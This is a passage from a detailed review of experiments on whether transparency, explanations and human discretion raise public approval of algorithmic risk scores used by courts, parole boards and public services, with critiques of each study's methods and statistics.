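Under the registered plan, a computer would assign each participant to a version at random, and the paper also describes the assignment as random. But the paper's list of sessions shows that the versions ran on different dates. The team ran the four versions with an obliged judge from 20 to 28 October and added participants on 15 and 16 November. It ran the four with a free judge from 29 October to 4 November and added participants between 17 and 23 November. The team never ran free-judge and obliged-judge versions on the same date, or versions with a federal developer and versions with a company on the same date.

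This weakens the main advantage of random assignment. The researchers recruited through Prolific, an online panel where the mix of people who sign up may vary by day and hour. If the later participants were warier of courts or of AI, their wariness could have hidden a preference for discretion. The comparison of developers is less vulnerable because the federal and private versions alternated over the weeks.

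The transparency result also held up when the researchers controlled for participants' attitudes, age, sex, income and education. Its coefficient changed only from 0.427 to 0.480. The coefficient for obliging the judge moved from −0.118 to −0.208 and was still not significant. This larger shift may mean that the people who read about free and obliged judges differed somewhat to begin with. Both pairs of figures come from a fuller model and apply to one particular combination of the other details.

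The plan had also called for a representative sample of 2,000. More people than that took part, but their average age was 34, two-thirds were women, and 69% had a university degree. About a third of those who started did not finish. The average of 3.24 therefore does not reliably show how many people in Britain would approve of such a tool. The gap between the versions depends less on who took part, unless older or less educated people care about different details.

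### Seven minutes of conversation

After rating the AI, each participant discussed it for seven minutes in an anonymous text chat with two others who had read the same version. The researchers told participants beforehand that their contributions might influence real policy, and asked afterwards whether anyone wanted to change their answer.

The paper reports that average approval fell from 3.42 before the chat to 2.89 after it. This would be a drop of half a point, more than twice the effect of transparency. But the average before the chat was 3.24 for the whole sample, and the later figure rests on 525 answers, the number of people who said they had changed their minds. The 3.42 is apparently the starting average of those 525. The other 2,162 people who chatted kept their original answers. Counting them as zero change gives

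$$\frac{525 \times (2.89 - 3.42)}{2687} \approx -0.10$$

Conversation therefore lowered approval by about a tenth of a point on average, roughly half the size of the transparency effect.

The direction is still interesting because supporters outnumbered opponents at the start, so the chats should have raised approval if both sides had been equally persuasive. Instead, approval depended on whom people met.

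| Starting views of the two chat partners | Average change in approval |
|---|---|
| Both in favour | −0.01 |
| One in favour, one unsure | −0.04 |
| Balanced | −0.14 |
| One against, one unsure | −0.23 |
| Both against | −0.32 |

Two opponents could lower someone's approval by a third of a point, while two supporters did not raise it. The researchers conclude that pessimists were more persuasive. No group spent seven minutes thinking alone, so part of the fall may have come from reflection. But partners were assigned at random, so the difference between rows is probably due to the partners.

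The researchers also used a computer to score how positive or negative the messages were and how closely their wording matched the arguments participants had written for and against the AI. Tone had no detectable effect on the other members of the group. The position people argued for had an effect, but it accounted for only about 7% of the partners' total influence. Word counts are a crude way to measure an argument, so the true share could be larger.

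The chats' effect on the preference for a federal developer is less clear. The regression measured the direction in which opinions changed, so each partner in favour of the AI had a positive coefficient (0.250) and each partner against it a negative one (−0.392). Having read about a federal tool had a coefficient of −0.434. Read in the same way, this means that approval of the federal tool fell further, at least when the judge was free and the developers had made no adjustment for discrimination. Hüning and colleagues instead interpret the coefficient to mean that these participants were less likely to change their opinion. A larger fall would not be surprising, since the federal tool started with more approval to lose. It would mean that a public developer's advantage in a survey shrinks once people discuss the tool.

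### American experiments with more features

*Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation* (Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) avoided one of the Hamburg experiment's main problems. In January 2019, the researchers recruited 661 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for a conjoint experiment on sentencing. Respondents saw pairs of algorithms that a judge might use and chose the one they preferred. The experiment randomly varied six features: the human role, the source of the data, the number of facts about each defendant, the number of past cases, the developer, and the transparency of the code.

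The experiment varied the developer and the code's transparency separately, so a preference for transparent code could not simply reflect a preference for public developers. The researchers report that respondents strongly favoured transparent code and also favoured keeping a human involved. The preference for transparent code is some evidence that the Hamburg participants were not reacting only to the word "federal", though Americans choosing between sentencing tools may not reason like Britons judging an early-release tool.

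The amount of data influenced respondents even more than these safeguards. In a forced choice, the average option wins half the time. Among the data features, only the largest values won more often than that. These were 137 facts per defendant, as in COMPAS, and training data from 500,000 or a million past cases. None of the descriptions mentioned accuracy, and the researchers point to earlier work in which a model with two facts predicted as well as COMPAS. Respondents apparently took quantity as a sign of quality. The Hamburg scenarios gave no accuracy figures either, so respondents there may have favored a federal developer partly because they took it as a sign of quality.

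The researchers plotted the effects but did not list them in the text, so the size of these effects cannot be compared precisely with the Hamburg figures. It is also unclear what they meant by the "human role". They describe it variously as a role in designing the algorithm, a role in determining the final score, and the presence of humans when officials make the decision. The difference matters because a judge who may disregard Reed's 5 points has discretion, while a person who helps to calculate them does not.

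Two further tests in the same study suggest that preferences about transparency and human involvement vary from person to person or are not very firm. When respondents ranked the six features by importance, more than 200 put the number of past cases first, but they disagreed about where to place transparency and the human role. In the other test, respondents had 15 seconds to click open boxes that hid an algorithm's features. Most of the 231 people who completed it seem to have clicked at random or in screen order. The human role received about ten more first clicks than the other features. Those who opened it first also tended to rank it higher, but the correlation was weak (0.14). Respondents then stated whether they would support the algorithm's use in their home state, but the researchers analysed the clicks and not how the features affected these answers.

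Two of the same researchers had earlier reached a seemingly different conclusion. In *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019) ran experiments on forecasts of political events and of reoffending. People trusted algorithms quite readily compared with other sources of advice, even when they knew little about the algorithm or had read that humans were just as good. In a conjoint experiment, the public cared little about several factors that commonly worry scholars. This finding is too general to count for or against transparency or discretion on its own, but it is consistent with the modest size of the Hamburg effects.

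It may also matter that advice can sway an official who is free to ignore it. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, studied 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law. They voiced doubts about AI, but when they forecast reoffending, they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. They relied on algorithms less in sentencing, where prosecutors and experienced probation officers influenced them most. If real judges behave the same way, those who are free to ignore the score may decide much as they would if they had to consider it. Hamburg participants who suspected this would have had little reason to prefer a judge who was free to ignore the score.

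### Explanations, hearings and a human in charge

In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) tested a wider set of safeguards. Each of 1,213 US adults judged whether five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme were acceptable, fair and efficient. Nine features of the proposals varied at random. The researchers expected acceptance to rise with accuracy, transparency, explanations, oversight, consultation, human involvement and development inside government.

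The features that stood out gave the affected person some standing in the process. People found an algorithm more acceptable if the agency notified those affected, explained its decisions, offered a hearing and kept a human involved. Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner, was notified but received no explanation or hearing.

This result differs from the Hamburg one. Development inside government is the closest match to the Hamburg idea of transparency, but Haim and Yogev do not include it among the key components of public support, though it may still have had some effect. Human involvement, which looks like discretion, did increase acceptance. The results probably differ in large part because participants were comparing different things. In every Hamburg scenario a judge made the final decision, so no participant had to consider a decision made without a human.

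People may therefore want a human in charge without having a firm view on how much weight that human should give the score. The American courtroom experiment by Fine and colleagues fits this idea, because most of the fall in favourable words came when the judge relied on the tool alone.

In Haim and Yogev's experiment, the policy area influenced acceptability and fairness more than any other feature did, while accuracy had the most influence on perceived efficiency. An average across many government programmes may therefore be a poor estimate of what people want from a parole score.

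### Where the findings agree

| Experiment | Setting | Transparency | Discretion or human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hüning and colleagues | Early release, UK | A federal developer raised approval | No clear effect of freeing the judge |
| Waggoner and colleagues | Sentencing, US | People preferred transparent code | People preferred a human role |
| Haim and Yogev | Government programmes, US | Explanations and notice raised acceptability | Human involvement raised acceptability |

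All three experiments found that some form of openness helps. This makes it more likely that openness matters in general, but only one study tested each form. The two American experiments also found that people want a human involved. The Hamburg null result concerns how much freedom a judge should have once she is already in charge, so it does not contradict that finding.

No court experiment seems to have found that transparency and discretion both raise approval. The sentencing experiment comes closest, but it used a forced choice, which measures preference rather than approval, and the human role it described may not have involved discretion. None of the three experiments compared an advisory score with one that decides the outcome by rule, which is the change Louisiana made.

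A Norwegian study would come nearer to that comparison. Bentsen and Johannesson's *Would People Reject AI Judgments as Being Procedurally Unfair?* describes a vignette experiment with a representative sample from the Norwegian Citizen Panel, a regular national survey. In its scenarios, AI either supports a human judge or decides independently, and the experiment also tests whether it matters if the system can be explained. The results do not seem to have been published, and they would concern perceived fairness, not approval. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger pair of experiments that also measured perceived fairness, comparing a human, an algorithm and a human who reviews an algorithm's recommendation.

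## Which kinds of transparency raise approval, and why?

Researchers have studied the four kinds of transparency very unevenly. In *Trust and transparency in algorithmic governance*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) observes that researchers studying government algorithms have focused on explanations and access to source code and neglected the organisations that run the software. Most of the experiments measured trust or perceived fairness, so they are only indirect evidence about approval.

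### Public oversight

The main evidence on public oversight of court tools is still the Hamburg experiment, in which people preferred a federal developer to a private company, perhaps for reasons unrelated to oversight. A better test of oversight would keep the developer the same and tell only some participants that an independent auditor checks the tool every year and can suspend it. No one seems to have run such an experiment on reoffending forecasts. The result is hard to guess because mentioning an auditor might reassure people but might also remind them that the tool can go wrong.

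### Open code and understandable code

There is more evidence on algorithms whose logic people can read. In the American sentencing experiment, participants preferred algorithms with transparent code, but they were only told that the code was open and never had to understand it. They may have liked openness as a principle, or assumed that an expert would check the code.

In two earlier experiments, reported in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen separately tested the effects of accessibility (outsiders can obtain the algorithm) and explainability (people can learn in understandable terms how it reached its result). One scenario involved a refused visa application, where officials had little discretion, and the other involved suspected welfare fraud, where they had a lot.

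Explanations had a clearer effect on trust than access did, and Grimmelikhuijsen concluded that access alone is not enough to win citizens' trust. Transparency also raised trust in the human decision-maker to some extent. If the same is true in court, a judge who explains a risk score may gain some trust for herself as well as for the tool.

The effects were not consistent across the two scenarios. Discretion may not be the reason, because a refused visa and an accusation of fraud differ in many other ways, including how much sympathy a reader is likely to have for the person involved.

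*A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the research in China. Explanations again raised trust, but this time access did too, so FORRT's online atlas of replications records the result as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. The benefit of explanations now looks fairly solid, but the benefit of access may depend on the country.

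Publishing a tool as simple as the invented bail court's almost amounts to explaining it, because anyone who has the points table can see why Mara Reed scored 5. Publication is therefore likely to raise approval of the Public Safety Assessment more than approval of a tool too complicated for outsiders to follow. Whether a court should give up some accuracy for a simpler tool is a separate question.

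The robot-judge experiments by Chen and colleagues also suggest that people value decisions they can follow. The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret, and also when the parties got a hearing. The researchers think the two measures might even close the gap.

### Explaining a ruling to the person who lost

None of these studies shows how people would react to an explanation after losing in court. Marius Claudy and colleagues at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked (a process explanation), another of how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third received none. The results appear in UCD Smurfit School's 2026 press release, *People trust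 unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

Participants then answered on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust is confidence that the process is reliable, and affective trust is emotional confidence in it.

| Average answer | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

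The 1.40-point rise in cognitive trust is large. It is 23% of the scale's 6-point range, whereas having a federal developer changed approval by about 5% of its scale in the Hamburg experiment. The comparison is rough, since trust in a ruling may be easier to change than approval of a policy.

Still, the press release's headline is more optimistic than its figures justify. If the scales ran from 1 to 7, cognitive trust ended only just above the midpoint of 4, and affective trust stayed below it. The average participant still leaned towards appealing after either explanation. A fairer headline might be that explanations moved people from clear distrust to near indifference.

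The figures also cannot settle which explanation works better. Intention to appeal was 0.13 points lower after the outcome explanation than after the process explanation. The release does not state how widely answers varied, but a standard deviation of about 1.5 would be typical for such a scale. With three groups of about 286 people, the standard error of the difference would be

$$1.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{286} + \frac{1}{286}} \approx 0.13$$

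The gap is about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The falls of 0.80 and 0.93 compared with no explanation are far too large to be likely by chance.

Some of the gain may have come from suspicion in the comparison group, whose participants learned that AI had helped a court rule against them and then heard nothing more about it. The release also does not quote the explanations, but if they were long, participants may have trusted the process partly because a longer text seemed more careful. The researchers could check this by giving a fourth group an equally long text about something irrelevant, such as the history of the court.

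Other research also casts doubt on whether the type of explanation matters much. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns et al., 2018) compared several ways of explaining automated decisions about matters such as loans and insurance. The type of explanation affected perceived justice mainly when participants could compare several types. When participants kept seeing the same type, differences between the situations obscured any effect of the explanation. A defendant is likely to see only one explanation of one score, so she has nothing to compare it with.

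### Published error rates

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether publishing error rates raises approval of court tools. The effect probably depends on how high the rates are, because an error rate measures the tool's quality.

In the invented bail court, 39% of the people whom the police did not rearrest had a medium or high score. Reading this figure would probably lower approval among residents who had assumed that the tool was nearly always right, but might raise it among those who had assumed that it was no better than a coin toss. An experiment that showed one figure to half its participants would therefore measure the effect of that figure, not of openness. To measure the effect of openness, researchers would have to vary the rate, and preferably ask participants to guess it first.

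The Toronto loan experiment gives some reason to expect that publishing error rates would lower approval, because participants judged the model more harshly than the human analyst after seeing a single mistake. But seeing one vivid mistake may affect people differently from reading a percentage. Keeping the rates secret also may not protect an agency for long, since journalists can sometimes calculate them, as ProPublica did for COMPAS.

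### Respect as an explanation for trust

Claudy and colleagues think that explanations raise trust mainly through procedural justice. On their account, a person who receives an explanation understands the AI better and also takes the explanation as a sign that the court thinks she deserves to understand. She feels respected, so she considers the procedure fairer and therefore trusts the decision more, even though she lost. They found that respect was the most important part of this process, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

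Such percentages usually come from a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate step and a part that does not:

$$c = c' + a \times b$$

Here $c$ is the total effect of an explanation on trust, $a$ is its effect on how respected people feel, and $b$ is how much trust rises with each extra point of felt respect among people who received the same kind of explanation. $c'$ is the rest of the total effect, which does not occur through felt respect.

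Suppose an explanation makes people feel more respected by 1.5 points, and each point of respect is associated with 0.6 points more trust (both figures are invented). The part of the explanation's effect on trust that runs through respect is then 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 points. If the total effect is 1.4 points, as it was for cognitive trust in the Dublin study, respect accounts for 0.9 / 1.4, or 64%, of it. The other 0.5 points don't run through respect.

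An experiment that assigns explanations at random can show that they increase both trust and felt respect. It cannot show in the same way that respect increases trust, because respect was not assigned at random. People who already like the courts may rate both highly, and others may decide that they trust the ruling and then credit the court with respecting them. Either would make both $b$ and the percentage too large.

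Explanations might also raise approval by making the AI seem accurate. If people who think a system is accurate rate it more highly on everything, including respect, a mediation analysis that leaves out accuracy would wrongly attribute the effect of perceived accuracy to respect. This is plausible because Chen and colleagues found that people's preference for human judges seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on doubts about whether a party felt heard. The Dublin and robot-judge findings could both be right, since people's reasons for preferring a human may differ from their reasons for welcoming an explanation.

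The link between respect and procedural justice is also partly a matter of definition, because psychologists usually treat respect as one component of procedural justice. If the researchers measured procedural justice partly by asking about respect, higher ratings of respect would automatically raise the procedural justice score.

A better test would vary respect and explanation separately. Some participants could get a courteous letter that acknowledges their disappointment but explains nothing, and others could get a curt printout of the factors behind the score. If the letter raised trust about as much as the printout, that would be convincing evidence that respect raises trust.

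*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two Dutch experiments on systems that make recommendations to citizens who use digital police services. Any form of explanation raised trust and also affected trust-related behaviour. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. That fits the idea that respect matters, although the experiments did not vary respect itself.

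The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added specific instructions on how to get the result the person wanted. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier summary of the research, describes the effect as limited but real. The limited effect is notable because such instructions are arguably the most useful thing an explanation can contain.

*The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* describes a survey of 189 real defendants in Dutch criminal cases that did not involve AI. Those who felt more fairly treated trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest the outcome. A defendant one standard deviation higher on perceived fairness was on average half a standard deviation higher on trust and 0.45 lower on intention to protest. Age, legal assistance and earlier hearings together explained 7% of the variation in trust,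 and adding perceived fairness raised this to 31%.

These correlations make it more plausible that procedural justice matters when the stakes are real. But they have the same weakness as the mediation analysis. A light sentence may lead a defendant to think well of both the hearing and the judge.

### When fewer appeals are a bad sign

If people respond mainly to the effort or courtesy of an explanation, courts could win acceptance without making better decisions. A court could receive fewer appeals just by attaching a polite account of the AI to every ruling. UCD Smurfit School's release presents the fall in intended appeals as a sign of trust and legitimacy. Fewer appeals might be good, since hopeless ones waste the court's time and the appellant's money, but an appeal may be the only way to correct a wrong ruling.

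Suppose, with invented figures, that a court makes 1,000 rulings, 100 of them wrong, and that 40% of losers appeal whether the ruling was right or wrong. The court then starts to explain its rulings, and appeals fall by a quarter. This could happen in two very different ways.

| | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 correct rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 360 | 400 |
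| Explanation that only reassures | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Explanation that reveals mistakes | 60 | 240 | 300 |

With the reassuring explanation, people leave ten more wrong rulings unchallenged. With the revealing one, they challenge twenty more wrong rulings and file 120 fewer appeals against correct ones. The total number of appeals is the same in both cases, so a court that counted only appeals would not see the difference.

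The averages from Dublin have the same limitation. The press release does not mention a version in which the ruling contained a mistake, so the study probably cannot show whether explanations help people recognise one. Future researchers could add a version in which participants in Reed's position learn that a court dismissed the charge, then later read that her conviction added 2 points. An explanation should raise these participants' intention to appeal and lower that of participants whose scores were correct. It would do harm if it made participants with the mistaken score less likely to appeal.

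There is also no good evidence from real cases, at least in Britain. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose cases went through them. Evaluations had mostly asked the staff who used the systems about time saved and satisfaction. A real litigant's decision to appeal also depends on deadlines, costs and access to a lawyer, which an imagined ruling does not include.

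### Explanations that make a challenge possible

The risk that explanations falsely reassure people is not a good reason to withhold them. Reed cannot object to a mistaken conviction if she does not know that it counted toward the prediction. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, argue that explanations matter because they let people contest what an AI system has contributed to a case. They cite the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who call contestation without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor".

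Metikoš and van Domselaar compare several theories of why contestation is valuable. Utilitarians value it because it corrects errors, so on their view an explanation that discourages justified appeals has failed, however fair people feel the process was. On other theories, courts owe people a chance to contest decisions even if the outcome stays the same, because this respects their dignity, either as rational individuals or as members of a community. Respect in this sense means more than calming people down, so a court that explained its rulings only to discourage appeals would hardly be showing it.

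The European Union's highest court has taken a similar view, stating that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people contest a decision, according to Metikoš and van Domselaar. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes the case of an Austrian woman, known as CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the court ruled that she was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

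CK relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives a right to an explanation only for fully automated decisions. That right would not help someone whose judge merely consulted a score. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, fills this gap by giving people a right to meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Metikoš and van Domselaar think this right extends to systems that assist judges. They cite OxRec, which Sweden uses to predict reoffending among prisoners, as an example of software that supports officials without replacing them. In *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function*, Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2026) examine such rights in the EU, Brazil and China, and warn that opaque systems can stop litigants from contesting vital evidence.

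How much an explanation helps someone challenge a decision depends on what it contains. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish general explanations, which describe how a system usually works, from specific ones, which describe how it reached a particular result. ADELE, a pilot system that can predict the outcome of cases for Italian and Bulgarian judges, offers only a general explanation. Reed would not discover the mistaken conviction if she learned only that the court compares defendants with 1,000 earlier cases, but she would see it at once in a list of her points. Yet the general and specific explanations in the Dublin study lowered people's intention to appeal by similar amounts, so their willingness to accept a ruling is a poor guide to which explanation would help them challenge it.

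A specific explanation may also be inaccurate. Listing the points in a points table gives the real reasons for a score, but developers of a complex neural network may be able to offer only a plausible approximation of what the system did. Suppose the approximation attributed a high score to missed court dates when the system had relied on the defendant's neighbourhood. Her lawyer would waste the hearing arguing about court dates, and she might find the false explanation as convincing as a true one because she has no way to check it.

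Even an accurate account of the calculation may not show that the result is wrong. SmarterArticles, a blog, reports that three researchers in Germany have shown this mathematically for the most popular explanation methods. Reed could know that her lack of work added 1 point and still not know whether unemployment predicts reoffending in her county, or whether a court should hold it against her. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people also need justifications, meaning reasons why the system and its result are acceptable. A justification would help Reed decide what to contest. She could ask the court to correct a false entry in her record, but she might have to go to a higher court or the legislature to object to any use of employment.

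An explanation is also of limited use if nobody has the power to act on a challenge to the score. In Louisiana, a full account of Calvin Alexander's TIGER score might have revealed a mistake in his record. But if the record was correct, the account would have given him nothing to argue before the parole board, because his moderate score ruled out parole.

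## Does approval rise when a human can adjust the forecast?

If a parole board had been able to set aside Calvin Alexander's score, it could at least have heard his case. That power might also make the public more willing to accept such scores.

The evidence that people use an algorithm more when they can adjust its forecasts themselves is much stronger than the evidence that citizens approve of an algorithm more when an official can adjust its forecasts. A judge who consults a risk score is in the first situation, but most of the public is in the second.

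### Adjusting a forecast yourself

In three studies for *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if only very slightly, and they forecast better as a result. The researchers concluded that people want some control over a forecast, but not necessarily a lot.

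Their participants did not learn how the algorithm worked. Perhaps people who did would not need to adjust it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, using a different task. They asked 280 people on Prolific to predict how many bicycles customers would hire in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy and could get help from a model that was off by 80 bicycles on average, when average demand was 190.

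The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups with different degrees of control. The first group could either use the model's predictions unchanged or not use them. The second had the same choice, but those who used the predictions could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles. Both groups chose once, before making 20 predictions, and participants who chose not to use the model never saw its predictions. The third group always saw the model's predictions and could change them as much as they liked, so the researchers had no data on whether this group would have chosen to use the model.

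| Control over the model | Chose the model | Average error, in bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 51% (47 of 92) | 128 |
| Changes of up to 50 | 74% (65 of 88) | 110 |
| Any change | No choice offered | 100 |

Letting people make limited changes to the forecast raised use of the model by 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The increase is probably not due to chance, since Dietvorst and colleagues had found the same pattern with other forecasts.

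Control also made people more accurate, probably mainly because fewer of them abandoned the model. Their changes probably didn't improve its predictions, since even the group with complete freedom had a larger average error than the model's usual 80 bicycles. If the model's error over these 20 predictions was also about 80, people in the "no changes" group who rejected it must have been off by about 180 on average to raise the group's average error to 128.

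### Can a readable model replace control?

Within each of the three groups, Bohlen and colleagues showed some participants how the model worked. It was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each factor:

$$\text{predicted hires} = a + g_1(\text{temperature}) + g_2(\text{wind speed}) + \dots + g_6(\text{time of day})$$

Here $a$ is a starting value, and each $g$ is a curve that gives the effect of one of the six factors. The invented bail court's points table has the same structure, with a column of points in place of each curve. Participants who saw the curves therefore had readable logic, one of the four kinds of transparency.

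Seeing the curves made little difference to participants' choices, with 64% of those who saw them choosing the model, compared with 60% of those who did not. The margin of error on that difference is again about 14 points, so the curves could have lowered use by 10 points or raised it by 18. Readable logic may still increase use, but probably by less than letting people adjust the forecast does.

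The evidence is even weaker on whether making a model's logic readable can replace letting people adjust its forecast. If it can, the curves should have helped most when participants could not adjust the forecast, and the average errors do show such a pattern.

| Average error, in bicycles | Curves hidden | Curves shown | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 137 | 122 | 15 |
| Changes of up to 50 | 113 | 106 | 8 |
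| Any change | 103 | 97 | 6 |

But the first two reductions differ by only about 8 bicycles, with a margin of error of more than 30. The researchers' own test found no interaction between transparency and control, but it used these errors, not the choices. They calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect of transparency as small as the one they observed.

The curves may also have been a poor test of what transparency can do. Participants saw them once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had studied them. The explanation was also general. The curves showed how rain usually affects the model's forecasts, but not why the model predicted 240 hires for a particular wet Tuesday. An explanation of that forecast might have been more useful to someone deciding whether to change it.

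### From bicycles to bail

The bicycle task is structured like a bail decision. In both, a person sees a few facts and a model's forecast, knows the model is often wrong, and has to decide how far to follow it. The result suggests that judges would be more willing to use a risk score if they could adjust it, and that limiting the adjustment would not necessarily deter them.

The limit of 50 bicycles was fairly generous, at about a quarter of average demand. A similar limit on Mara Reed's 35% risk would let the judge move it to anywhere between about 26% and 44%. That could bring Reed below 33%, the level at which the median Californian in the bail survey would release a defendant. Even limited discretion could therefore change the outcome for people near a cutoff, but not for someone with a risk of 60%.

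The comparison fails in other ways. A participant who forecast bicycle hire badly lost part of a bonus and harmed nobody. A judge may depart from a score because she thinks the defendant deserves mercy, which has no equivalent in the bicycle task. Most importantly, participants were deciding whether to trust their own judgement. People who want to adjust a forecast themselves may not want a judge or parole board to do it, especially if they are the person being assessed.

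### Officials who can overrule a machine

The best experimental evidence about officials comes from *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023), which the Lithuanian court study cited. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited 1,598 Americans through Mechanical Turk and asked them to rate the fairness of various government procedures from 1 to 7. Each participant read about one of four procedures in three settings. In one setting, the authorities forecast violent crime in different parts of a city; in another, whether applicants to a school would graduate; and in the third, whether refugees would find work in a given place.

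In the human procedure, an official analysed the case and decided without software. In the machine procedure, an algorithm did both and no human could override it. The other two procedures used both an official and an algorithm, and gave the official discretion and the final say. The official always analysed the case personally as well as using the algorithm in the high-involvement procedure, but usually relied on the algorithm alone in the low-involvement one.

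| Average fairness | Human | High involvement | Low involvement | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugees | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |

The closest estimate here of the effect of discretion comes from comparing the low-involvement procedure with the machine procedure. The algorithm settles most cases in both, but an official can overrule it only in the low-involvement procedure. Across all settings, approval was 0.20 points higher for that procedure, about 3% of the scale. The difference was statistically significant overall (p = 0.017 in the regression that accounted for people answering three times), but not in the policing or refugee setting when each was analyzed separately.

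The gap in approval between high and low involvement was larger, at 0.36 points. Officials had the same formal power in both procedures, so the gap reflects whether they did their own analysis. People apparently cared at least as much about whether the official had looked at the case as about whether the official could overrule the machine. A court that gives judges complete discretion but only two minutes per defendant might therefore gain little approval.

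Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked how accurate each procedure would be. Participants expected high involvement to be the most accurate, which explained part of its advantage over the human procedure. They expected the machine to be about as accurate as the human (4.83 and 4.90) but still found it less fair. In the robot-judge experiments, by contrast, beliefs about accuracy seemed to explain much of the preference for a human. If people object to full automation for reasons other than accuracy, more accurate software may not overcome the objection.

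None of the three settings closely matches a reoffending forecast. The policing setting involves crime, but it rates places, and nobody goes to prison because of the rating. The school setting rates individuals by their records, and some are denied a place as a result, as some prisoners are denied parole, but the stakes are much lower. The study also measured perceived fairness rather than approval, and all four procedures, including the machine's, scored above the midpoint of 4 on average. The researchers did ask whether people wanted the procedure used on the public and on themselves, which is closer to approval. Answers did not seem to differ between the public and themselves.

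Still, the experiment includes a contrast that the Hamburg one lacked. Louisiana's parole board used to hold hearings at which TIGER was one consideration, which resembles high involvement. Prisoners with a moderate or high score now face something closer to the machine procedure. In the experiment, perceived fairness was 0.56 points lower for the machine procedure than for high involvement across the three settings. Louisianans may have reacted more or less strongly, but probably in the same direction.

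### Forecasting and deciding

A risk score can serve as a forecast for a judge or as the decision itself, and people might accept one use but not the other. Barysė and Sarel provide some evidence for this. Their Lithuanian respondents wanted less automation in the stages after a judge gathers information. The study was a survey, not an experiment, because everyone answered the same questions about all four stages of a judge's work.

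An advisory score automates part of the second stage, analysing the information. A binding score also automates part of the third, choosing a decision. Respondents' preferred levels of automation did not differ significantly between these two stages. If they had objected mainly to the judge's loss of discretion, they should have wanted much less automation in the third stage than in the second. They seem to have been almost as wary of software that analyses a case as of software that decides it.

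Lawyers differed from other respondents only at the last stage, carrying out the decision, which includes writing the ruling. At that stage they preferred less automation, by a further 0.29 points on a five-point scale. Barysė and Sarel suggest that lawyers may know from experience what a human judge adds, or may want to protect their paid work.

The questions were about courts in general, so respondents may have been thinking of divorces or unpaid debts. They also chose the level of automation they thought most likely to produce a fair outcome, so their answers don't show whether they would approve of a system that a court had already adopted. Of the 269 respondents, 143 had been to court, but only four as criminal defendants.

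### Visas and parking permits

People may value an official's judgement less when the decision is simple, so routine government services are a useful comparison. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2019 with 2,143 people in the UK. Participants chose between pairs of systems for issuing work visas or parking permits. An administrator processed every application, but the algorithm's share of the decision varied from 100% to 25%.

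In the low-discretion version of the parking task, the council gave out permits by location. In the high-discretion version, it gave them out according to need and caring responsibilities. The table shows how much each human share of the decision raised the chance that participants chose a system, compared with leaving it all to the algorithm.

| Human share of the decision | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
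|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1 point | +1 point | +4 points |
| 50% | +3 points | +1 point | +1 point |
| 75% | +4 points | +3 points | +1 point |

More human involvement raised approval slightly for visas and perhaps for the simpler parking permits. For parking permits where the council had a lot of discretion, participants seemed to prefer only a little human involvement. The researchers interpret this as a wish to limit human input, but the evidence is thin. They mark even the 4-point gain as significant only at the lenient 10% level. The two parking tasks also differed in who deserved a permit, so discretion may not explain the different results.

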